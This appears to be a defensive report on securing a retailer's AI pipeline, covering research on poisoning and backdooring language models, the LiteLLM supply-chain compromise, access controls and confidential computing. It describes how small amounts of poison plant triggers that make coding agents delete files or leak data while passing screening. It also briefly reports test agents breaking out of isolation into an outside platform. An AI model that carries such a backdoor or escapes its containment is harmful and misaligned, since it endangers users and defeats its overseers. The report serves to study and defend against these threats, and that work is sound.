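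Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned ones. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The successful poison was a set of ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact, in one case in a note about a routine software fix. Hu and colleagues also tried sample conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger. These would be easier to filter out, and they worked much less well, with rates of 3.2% and 0% for the two triggers at 4 billion parameters. The effect of the documents probably lasted better because later training taught the models how to hold a conversation but didn't contradict the planted "fact".

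Hu and colleagues argue that such prose gives filters little to detect. The detector results above make that plausible, but their experiment did not test it, because they added the poison to a web dataset that others had already filtered. The experiment shows what happens once poison is in the training data. The work of Graf and colleagues is a better guide to how much poison might get through.

Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens took about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried far smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model, using prose and the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and never on the same tasks without it. That figure comes from a single training run, and another single run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so random variation clearly affects results this small. The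 0.0005% result is evidence that a trace of poison can survive, but it does not establish how often.

It is also hard to predict from these small models how large ones will behave. The retailer's base model has 70 billion parameters, and the leading models are larger. The backdoor grew stronger with each increase in size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but three sizes are weak evidence for what happens in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they poisoned models with text favouring one brand over another. Before clean training, 0.1% poison raised the models' preference for the brand by roughly 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. Clean training cut the increase to 7.4 points in their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, and to 2.6 points in the largest, with 1.3 billion.

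The results may differ because the teams planted different behaviors. A mild preference for a brand competes with everything else the model has learned about that brand, whereas little in clean data contradicts a fixed command tied to an unusual situation. Neither team tested a model close in size to the retailer's. The retailer should not assume that 200,000 clean records will remove a fault from the base model, so choosing that model is also a security decision.

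### How much poison is enough

Describing poisoned data as a percentage of the training set can make an attack sound harder than it is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested whether larger training sets require more poison. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison was designed to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger.

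With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size tested, but with 100 it did not. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, so the extra clean text did not protect it.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which is what the retailer does. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic later training. The 2,500-document run by Hu and colleagues partly tests this, and its 1.4% result suggests that making a backdoor survive may be much harder than creating it. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, so 250 documents is not a general threshold.

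The percentage of poisoned data did matter in experiments by Draganov and colleagues, where 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Their poison nudged a model's general preferences and most of it had no trigger, which may explain why the percentage mattered. Since the retailer cannot know which kind of attack it will face, it should limit both the number of records and the share of the dataset that come from any one source.

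Training a small trial model on a suspicious batch of data can fail to reveal a problem, even though it is a natural test. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The 5,000 examples it produced contained lists of numbers and no German. A second model trained on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean number lists made for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it did not.

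In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so training cannot separate their effects. It tends to link the hidden habit to the task, which is more prominent, and the habit then does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, which makes the name the better explanation for it.

Clarke and colleagues expressed this in a simple statistical model:

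L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are p and n, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), the strength stays at 0.03, which is consistent with the number experiment, where general instruction data produced no German.

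The formula does not explain why enough poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data. The experiments mostly used adapters on two small language models, but the retailer also trains adapters, and its clean chats would closely resemble any poisoned ones. The retailer should therefore test a suspect batch both alone and mixed into the full dataset.

At Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that harmful training data can pass screening.

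### Tracing 400 bad records

Suppose the retailer's labelling contractor calls in week 16. Someone broke into a worker's account in week 12 and changed the labels on 400 records, and the contractor has a list of them. The records passed every check, because each one reads like a normal chat and together they make up only 0.2% of the dataset. (The comparison with the payment system would have caught them, but in this version of events the retailer had not yet built it.)

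Without lineage records, the retailer knows that it received bad data but not where the data went. It can search the current dataset, but that would not show whether last month's dataset contained the bad data. To be safe, it would have to distrust every adapter made since week 12, along with any trial versions that engineers did not report.

With lineage records, an engineer can look up the 400 hashes in the old manifests and trace each matching dataset version to the adapters trained on it.

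| Dataset version | Bad records in it | Replies written by suspect adapters | What the retailer trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | Adapter 11 |
| 12 | 400 | 0 | Adapter 12 and an engineer's trial adapter |
| 13 | 400 | 0 | Adapter 13 |
| 14 | 260 | 3,000 | Adapter 14 |
| 15 | 0 | 9,000 | Adapter 15 |

The bad records went into adapters 12, 13 and 14 and the trial adapter. A stricter duplicate rule happened to remove 140 of those records before adapter 14 was trained, which nobody would have remembered. In week 15, the retailer replaced the contractor's whole batch with recent chats, so none of the bad records went into adapter 15.

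Adapter 15 may still be affected, because its training data includes 9,000 replies that the earlier adapters wrote to customers. Draganov et al. and Clarke et al. both found that a model's output can pass on a trait that is not visible in the text. The replies make up only 4.5% of the data, so there may well be no effect, but the retailer has a reason to test adapter 15 more thoroughly before trusting it. The retailer knows this only because it recorded which adapter wrote each reply.

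If the contractor reports that it trained a model on the 400 records and saw no effect, the results of Clarke and colleagues make that weak evidence that the records are safe. The retailer should treat the four adapters as compromised and go back to adapter 11 while it decides how to retrain.

The lineage table did not detect the attack, and it would have been no use to the retailer if the contractor had never called. It helps only once somebody discovers an attack, which may be long afterwards, so the retailer should keep each manifest for at least as long as it keeps any adapter that came from it. The manifests need little storage. At 32 bytes per hash, a manifest of 200,000 records takes up 6.4 megabytes, and a year of weekly versions takes up about 330 megabytes.

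## Choosing and updating outside software and models

Manifests let the retailer trace each of its own 200,000 records. But outsiders wrote almost all of the software that processes those records, and they trained the base model, which has 70 billion weights. If any of that software is malicious, it can do as much damage on the training machines as an intruder could.

### What a pipeline inherits

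Engineers write most AI training code in Python and build it from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code. Anyone can publish a package on the Python Package Index (PyPI). Most packages depend on others, which the installer fetches automatically. If the retailer chooses 30 packages and each brings in eight more, the training machine ends up with 270 packages, 240 of which nobody at the retailer chose.

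A package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it, so a package that only draws progress bars can read customer records if the training program can. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways attackers can use packages to get malicious code into a program. They can publish a package under a name that resembles a popular one, take over a maintainer's account, or slip a malicious update into a legitimate package.

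Build tools are easier to overlook. These programs test, scan and package software before release, and they don't appear in the finished product. But they often run on machines that hold the credentials for publishing it.

Models and adapters come from public libraries where anyone can upload a file. Users merge adapters, rename them and upload the result, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research showing that backdoored adapters can spread this way. After a few merges, the person who uploaded an adapter may not know who trained its parts. The retailer trains its own adapter, so it can ban adapters from strangers.

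### Model files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer, including one that downloads and starts a program. Loading the file runs these instructions, so an engineer who loads a malicious model just to check its size also runs the attacker's code. Security researchers have found malicious pickle files in public model libraries.

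A newer format, safetensors, stores only the weights and a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights. The loading program copies the weights into memory and has no instructions to execute. The retailer can therefore accept only safetensors files. If a model it needs exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it on a disposable machine with no credentials or network connection. Microsoft also recommends malware scanning, which is worth doing but may miss an unfamiliar attack.

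The format protects only the weights file. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading program will run if the user permits it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) shows that such code can pick out secrets, such as passwords, from a company's data during fine-tuning. The retailer has removed card numbers from its chats, but they may still contain other secrets that customers typed into the support form. The retailer should refuse to run code that comes with a model and choose a base model that standard packages can load.

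*Model-as-a-Trojan* points out that neither safetensors nor a malware scanner checks how a model behaves when it runs. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, so a safetensors file can store it like any other part of the model.

### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, with the version and supplier of each. An AI bill of materials adds the models, adapters and datasets. The retailer's list would include the base model's developer, version and hash; the manifest hash of the dataset used to train each adapter; and the version and hash of each of the 270 packages.

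The list is most useful when a supplier announces a problem. An engineer can search it in a minute to find out whether and where the retailer uses the affected version. Without a list, someone has to inspect every machine.

A component list gives each component's name but doesn't describe its behavior, so the entry for a backdoored model looks the same as any other. The base model is a single entry, and the retailer cannot list its training text unless the developer discloses it. A list of what is in the finished assistant also leaves out the build tools. Many builds run on machines that exist for only a few minutes, so a list of what is installed today won't include a package that one of them fetched last Tuesday. The retailer should automatically generate a list for every build, include the build tools, and keep it with the build's log.

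### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through a single interface. It often has access to the user's account keys for all of those companies, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that many teams run automatically to look for security flaws before a release. On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to take over parts of Trivy. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they published a malicious version of the scanner and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs it inside GitHub's automated builds. A tag is a label that its owner can move, so teams that requested the same version as the week before received the attackers' code, which searched the build machines for credentials.

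According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the compromised scanner exposed an access token that let its holder publish releases of LiteLLM. On 24 March, the attackers used it to publish versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, both containing malware. They did not change the source code on GitHub. Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing package, notes in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that someone who reviewed only that code would have found nothing wrong.

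The malware gathered passwords, cloud keys and database credentials and sent them to the attackers. Datadog found that version 1.82.7 ran it when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, while version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started. A machine with 1.82.8 could therefore leak its credentials while running a program that didn't use LiteLLM. PyPI's less detailed account describes the malware as running on installation.

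PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. PyPI puts the total exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which it received 13 reports and recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions.

Those figures give a rough idea of how many users took the newest version automatically:

- 119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 downloads a minute
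- usual rate: 15–20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute
- 783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%

PyPI puts the share at 40–50%. The calculation gives 53% for 15 million installs and 39% for 20 million, and it assumes that traffic in those hours was typical. It also doesn't measure how many victims there were, because one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day. Still, it suggests that about half of all installs requested a particular older version and so avoided the malware.

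On 27 March, the same campaign reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services. The malicious releases stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. This time PyPI's software blocked them automatically, after people PyPI had marked as trusted reported them.

Similar attacks have continued. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents stole cloud and GitHub credentials when Python started.

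### Fixing versions and protecting the right to publish

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, including indirect dependencies. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it doesn't match the lock file. If the retailer had locked LiteLLM at version 1.82.6 on 20 March, its machines would have kept installing that version throughout the attack.

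The version number alone gives weaker protection than the version number and file hashes together. A release can contain several files for different kinds of computer, and someone who stole a publishing token could previously add a new file to a release that was years old. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, though no confirmed attack on PyPI was known to have used this route. Newer releases still accept files, so the retailer needs the hashes too. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a command many engineers use to record their packages, saves only names and versions.

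Build tools need the same treatment. A team can request a Trivy component by commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code, instead of by tag. Moving 76 tags would not have affected a team that did this. The program that fetches the code also has to check that it matches the hash. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2026 in four major coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. The agents requested plugins by commit hash but never made this check. The retailer can test its own tools by altering one byte of a locked package and confirming that the installation fails.

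The attackers could use the publishing token days after stealing it because it was long-lived. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers instead, in which a project's build system obtains a short-lived token for each release. LiteLLM and Telnyx both switched after the attacks. Malicious code inside the build job could still use the new token before it expires, so this is not the complete fix that Mozilla.ai's post calls it. PyPI also suggests that a person approve each release, which would make such misuse harder. The retailer cannot require its suppliers to adopt these practices, but it can favour packages released this way and release its own internal packages the same way.

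### Waiting before installing

An engineer who refreshed a lock file during those 2 hours and 32 minutes could have recorded the malware's hash. The installer would then have accepted the malicious file because its hash matched. PyPI therefore also recommends a waiting period, which means setting the installer to ignore any release less than, for example, three days old.

Three days is about 28 times as long as the LiteLLM exposure and 19 times as long as the Telnyx one. PyPI had blocked the malicious releases long before an installer with that setting could have installed them. Other recent attacks were similarly short. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that poisoned versions of chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages were live for roughly two hours in September 2025. Datadog reports that an attack on the Axios package went undiscovered for about three hours, and that one known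 as s1ngularity was online for about four.

Some attacks last much longer. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a review by the developer William Woodruff of ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. Most had a window of less than a week, and Woodruff estimated that waiting would cut exposure by 80–90%, but one of the ten, a backdoor in the compression tool XZ, went unnoticed for about five weeks. Datadog also expects patient attackers to write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period is over. Luck may also have played a part in the LiteLLM case. According to an account repeated in Mozilla.ai's post, people noticed the malware only because a bug in it crashed a machine.

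The retailer also has to decide where to enforce the wait. A setting in the project's files has no effect when an engineer installs a package by hand in another folder. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which all downloads pass through a company server that refuses most releases less than seven days old. The server refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, about six a day, and those that Jurković checked were all normal releases. This is a small inconvenience for a system that protects everyone. Settings can also fail silently. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions a compromise in which an old version of one installer had ignored its waiting period. The retailer can test its own settings by trying to install a package published that morning.

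Waiting to install updates delays urgent patches. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier research that associated out-of-date packages with greater security risk. If a supplier announces a serious flaw and releases the fix on Monday, a retailer that waits three days is exposed until Thursday.

Security fixes are usually exempt from the waiting period. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, but it still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). An attacker could try to abuse the exemption by presenting malware as an urgent fix, a worry some of Brockmeier's readers raised. The retailer should have a second engineer read the security notice, confirm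 that the flaw affects its systems, and exempt only the version that fixes it.

Cal Paterson raises a different objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. He argues that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, because somebody has to install a release before anyone notices that it is malicious. Woodruff replied that people who wait rely on security companies, which profit from finding malware quickly. Months earlier, he had answered the worry that waiting would stop working if everyone did it, pointing out that some people will always install new releases immediately.

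PyPI's account partly supports both of them. "Concerned users" sent the 13 reports about LiteLLM, which fits Paterson's view, but PyPI also relies on researchers who routinely scan new packages. Scanning can find malware before it harms anyone, so waiting would still help if everyone did it, although malware that scanners miss would probably take longer to discover.

Paterson would rather have the package index hold back every new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it, as the Debian operating system does for 2–10 days before packages enter its testing version. Woodruff agreed that this would be better but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. Until an index adopts such a queue, the retailer is safer waiting to install new releases. During the wait, it can also scan them on an isolated machine and report anything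 suspicious.

### Models that were malicious when published

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, a study that measured the danger from checkpoints (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026).

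The researchers considered an attacker who adapts an open-weight model, hides a backdoor in it and offers it to the public. They used two models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, that people can run on their own computers. The backdoor was meant to make the model delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or open the computer to remote control when a trigger appeared in material the agent was reading. They tested the attack on five well-known open-source projects not used in training.

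In the versions with the most poison, which had one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the attack succeeded in 84–95% of trials, depending on the model and the harmful action. Without the trigger, the models gave the harmful command in only one of the six combinations of model and action, in 5% of trials. When there was at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the attack never worked on the unfamiliar projects. Someone who could slip only a few records into another person's dataset would therefore have struggled with this attack, but someone who publishes a whole model can use as much poison as they like. These tests covered only two small models from one family, so they can't be used to set a safe amount of poison, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to teach a simpler behaviour.

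Adding the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding, but further training on harmless tasks restored some of the lost ability. The table shows average percentage scores on two standard tests.

| Model and test | Original | With backdoor | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, terminal tasks | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion, software repairs | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, terminal tasks | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
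| 9 billion, software repairs | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The further training barely affected the backdoor, which still worked in 96% of trials on the smaller model and 84% on the larger. Syros and colleagues conclude that the models regained most or all of their lost ability. That is fair for the smaller model, which ended up better than the original at terminal tasks, so a user comparing scores might well prefer the malicious version. The larger model caught up only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded.

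The researchers also made backdoors that worked only in one particular coding program. Under the right conditions, these worked in 63% of trials with the smaller model and 95% with the larger, but they never worked in another program. The retailer should therefore test a model in the same setup its customers will use, with the order and refund tools connected, though even this test can miss the trigger.

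A hash check cannot catch a model like this. The publisher computes the hash after adding the backdoor, and the retailer's copy matches because nobody has altered the file since. A valid signature would add only proof of who published the file. The hash in a lock file protected LiteLLM users because they had recorded it from an earlier, clean version, but a model that was malicious from its first release has no such version to record a hash from.

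Comparing a model with its original version can still expose tampering. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes another Microsoft study, in which researchers created a backdoor without training by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, small computing units within the model. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. It makes large changes in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, so an engineer who has the developer's original weights can look for the difference. Detection is unreliable without the original, and Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos cautioned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

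A waiting period also helps less with models than with packages. The LiteLLM malware acted on many machines within hours, so people noticed. A backdoored model may behave normally for everyone until the trigger appears, perhaps a year later. The retailer should download its base model from the developer's own account, not use someone else's improved copy, and keep the original file for later comparisons. It should also keep the €50 refund cap in case the model is malicious anyway.

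## Controlling access and encrypting data and weights

A €50 refund cap protects the retailer from a malicious model only if the model cannot change or bypass the cap. The retailer should also limit what people can do, because a single stolen password made the Monday attack possible. Before building the pipeline, it should list what each person and program may do and set its systems to block everything else.

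### Who may do what

| Who or what | May | May not | Login or token lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data staff | View records on screen; propose changes to the dataset | Download records; approve their own changes; open adapters, logs or backups | 8 hours |
| Training job | Read the base model and one approved dataset; write one new adapter | Reach the internet; change the dataset; overwrite or delete older adapters | 6 hours |
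| Release staff | Put a tested adapter on the live servers, if a second person approves | Read customer records; alter an adapter; change the refund cap | 1 hour |
| Running assistant | Look up the current customer's orders; request refunds of up to €50 | See other customers' orders; change its own prompt; write to the training data | 15 minutes, renewed automatically |
| Outside auditors | Read settings and logs; send agreed test requests | Change anything; read whole customer records | 8 hours, and never past the end of the audit |

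With these permissions, someone who steals a data engineer's login can propose poisoned records but cannot approve them or delete the old adapters. The thief can still read customer records on screen. A limit of 500 records per account per day would restrict the theft to a small part of the dataset, because reading all 200,000 records would take 400 days.

Permissions tend to accumulate, for example when an engineer changes teams and keeps the old access, or when someone gives a failing training job administrator rights and forgets to remove them. The retailer can compare the permissions it has granted with those that people and programs used in the past 90 days, and withdraw any that went unused. A long list of unused permissions suggests that nobody is maintaining the table.

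### Separate environments

The retailer runs three environments, each with its own accounts, storage and network. In the development environment, engineers test ideas on invented customer records. The training environment holds the real records and has no internet connection. The live environment runs the assistant and connects to the order and refund systems. Files move between environments only at fixed points. Approved code and packages enter the training environment, tested adapters enter the live environment, and copies of chats go back to the holding area for new records.

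This separation fails if one credential works in more than one environment. For example, an engineer fixing a bug may copy the live database password into development, where protection is weaker. A simple test is to try each environment's credentials in the other two, and all six combinations should fail.

Access controls also have to contain the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

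### Short-lived credentials and second approvals

A training job should use a token, a piece of data that works as a temporary pass, instead of a password. When the job starts, the platform that launched it confirms the job's identity to a credential service, which looks up what the job is allowed to access and issues the token. The token gives access to one dataset and one output folder, and expires after six hours, when the run should be over.

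The attackers who published the malicious LiteLLM releases used a token that still worked days after it leaked. By contrast, a thief who copies the assistant's 15-minute token at a random moment has seven and a half minutes on average to use it. Short lifetimes help less if the intruder controls the machine, because the intruder can keep requesting new tokens. The retailer can limit this risk by accepting each token only from the machine it was issued to, and by shutting down any machine it suspects is compromised.

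Some actions are dangerous enough to need approval from two people. For the retailer, these are changing the dataset, releasing an adapter, raising the refund cap, granting permissions and deleting backups. The system should tie each approval to the hash of the exact change, so that nobody can get a harmless file approved and then swap in a different one. It should also check that the two approving accounts belong to different people, since an administrator may have several accounts.

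Requiring a second approval fails when approvers stop reading the changes. Someone who approves 40 changes in ten minutes has spent an average of 15 seconds on each. The retailer can test for this by occasionally submitting a change with an obvious fault, and can keep the workload reasonable by not requiring approval for trivial changes.

### Limits on the assistant's own tools

Some prompt injections will succeed, so the limits on the assistant have to be enforced outside the model. The refund system is ordinary code and can cap refunds whatever the model writes.

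When the assistant requests a refund, it sends an order number and an amount. The refund system takes the customer's identity from the login session, not from the assistant's text. It then checks that the order belongs to that customer, that the amount is no more than €50, and that the total refunded on the order does not exceed its price. The order database should also use the session identity and return only that customer's orders, so that the assistant cannot reveal anyone else's data even if an attacker fully deceives it.

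Even with a cap on each refund, an attacker who finds a phrase that always works and uses it on 10,000 orders from fake or stolen accounts could cost the retailer up to €500,000. A daily ceiling prevents most of that loss. If the assistant normally pays out 300 refunds a day averaging €25, or €7,500 in total, a ceiling of €15,000 means a person has to review any refunds beyond twice the normal daily total. During a product recall, honest customers will also have to wait, so someone who can raise the ceiling with a second person's approval needs to be on duty.

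Each extra tool gives an attacker another route. An assistant that can email any address or load web pages can leak a customer's data. The retailer's assistant needs neither ability, so the retailer should leave both out.

### AI servers open to the internet

These permissions are useless if a server answers requests without checking who sent them. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a survey by Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are internet addresses where AI software answers requests. Only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the server responds.

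Mysterium sells a privacy service, so alarming numbers are good advertising for it. A scan like this cannot show how many AI systems in general lack a login, because it mostly misses well-protected ones. Some of the endpoints may have been public demonstrations or decoys, and others may have required a key at a later step. The count also does not show whether anyone stole anything.

*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys, which scans the public internet and sells security tools, found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025. That is seven times the Mysterium figure, probably because the two companies counted different things. Censys acknowledged that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable. But it could read the software version on 89% of the exposed servers running n8n, a tool that connects AI models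 to other services, and 76% of those had at least one critical flaw. n8n also stores credentials for those services, so breaking into one server can give an attacker access to many other systems.

A gateway can still let attackers in if it accepts an example key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tried an example administrator key on 3,074 exposed LiteLLM servers, and 294 accepted it. The retailer should scan its addresses every week from outside its network. Only the customer chat should respond, and every example or default key should fail.

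### Limiting what can leave

Egress is data leaving a protected network. Limiting its speed barely delays theft of the small adapter, and the customer records are not much larger. The table is based on two kilobytes per record.

| What a thief copies | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 140 gigabytes | 31 hours | 13 days |
| All 200,000 records | 400 megabytes | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 53 minutes |
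| Adapter | 200 megabytes | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 27 minutes |

The retailer cannot set the limit much lower on its live servers, because they have to answer customers. A million replies a day at 1.5 kilobytes each add up to 1.5 gigabytes, an average of 0.14 megabits a second, with higher peaks. The adapter is about the size of three hours of replies, so a thief could hide it in normal traffic by sending it out slowly.

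Restricting where machines can send data works better for small files. The training machines have no reason to contact the internet, so a firewall can block every outgoing connection except those to the retailer's own storage. The live servers can send replies only to the company's chat gateway. Any attempt to connect elsewhere should fail and raise an alert, and a harmless test upload from each machine will confirm that it does.

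Leading AI companies describe a similar combination for much larger files. In June 2024, OpenAI said several people had to approve access to storage holding sensitive research weights, and its research environment could connect only to listed internet addresses. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. It said the size of its models made the bandwidth limits useful. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Anthropic presented its measures as a defence against sophisticated non-state attackers.

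### Encryption and key storage

Encryption at rest protects stored files, and encryption in transit protects data moving between machines. The retailer needs both everywhere, including on its internal network, where an intruder may be listening. Encryption in use protects data in the memory of a running machine, which the other two don't cover.

The retailer gives every stored file its own 32-byte data key, encrypts that key with a master key, and stores the encrypted key next to the file. The master key never leaves a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts small pieces of data. To open the adapter, a live server sends the encrypted data key to the module, which checks the server's permissions and returns the decrypted data key.

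This makes the master key easy to replace. A year's 52 adapters take up 10.4 gigabytes, but the retailer has to re-encrypt only their data keys, which total less than two kilobytes. If a data key leaks, the retailer must re-encrypt the whole file, and that doesn't protect copies a thief already has.

The module will decrypt files for any account with permission, so an intruder with the right login can read them without stealing a key. Key permissions should therefore follow the same table as file permissions. Losing the master key would make every backup unreadable, so the retailer should keep a second module at another site and regularly open an old adapter with it.

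### How confidential computing works

The retailer rents its live servers, so the cloud company's administrators could in principle read customer chats and the adapter from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It involves the main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic.

1. The retailer prepares the software for the server and records its measurement, a hash of what the machine should load at launch.
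2. The cloud company starts an isolated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's own software never has. The GPU starts in a matching mode, and the hardware encrypts the links between the chips.
3. The processor measures the software that actually loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU produces a report of its own. This process is called attestation.
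4. A verification service checks both reports. In the system that Intel documents, Intel's service checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's.
5. The retailer's key service compares the measurement with the recorded one. If they match, it sends the key for the adapter, which the server decrypts inside the protected memory. If they differ, the adapter stays locked.

A matching measurement proves only that the expected software is running. If that software has a flaw, or the adapter contains a backdoor, confidential computing will still protect the faulty version. It also does not protect against prompt injection.

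The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the setup. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested models with 7 and 30 billion weights, also on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared performance on the newer B200 with protection on and off, using the same machine.

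| Test | Hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% less throughput, shrinking with larger workloads |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% less throughput; first word 21.8% and 27.8% later |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

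Wang and colleagues report larger throughput losses than the table does, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed.

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. With protection on, each command passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In a simulation of a model producing text, each step needed about 181 commands, and protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. When they packaged the whole step as a single command, it took only 4% longer. Training on eight GPUs remains much slower with protection on because traffic between GPUs also needs encryption, and packaging commands does not remove that delay.

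Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures, although their comparisons are careful and they also published the bad results. If the retailer needs 20 servers without protection, a 3% loss means renting one more and a 17.5% loss means renting five more. The retailer should measure its own assistant at its busiest hour, because Wang and colleagues found that their larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection on and about 40 without it.

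### Attacks on confidential computing

In 2025, researchers repeatedly broke these protections with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published that October, extended the approach to the DDR5 memory in current servers. It exploits encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, so an attacker who watches for long enough can work out secrets. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also defeats attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on attestation of the main processor.

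Intel (2025) replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning its product does not promise to stop them. AMD, the other main manufacturer, took the same position. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, reports that AMD planned no firmware updates. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proper fix would require changing the memory encryption inside the processor, so waiting for one is unrealistic for now.

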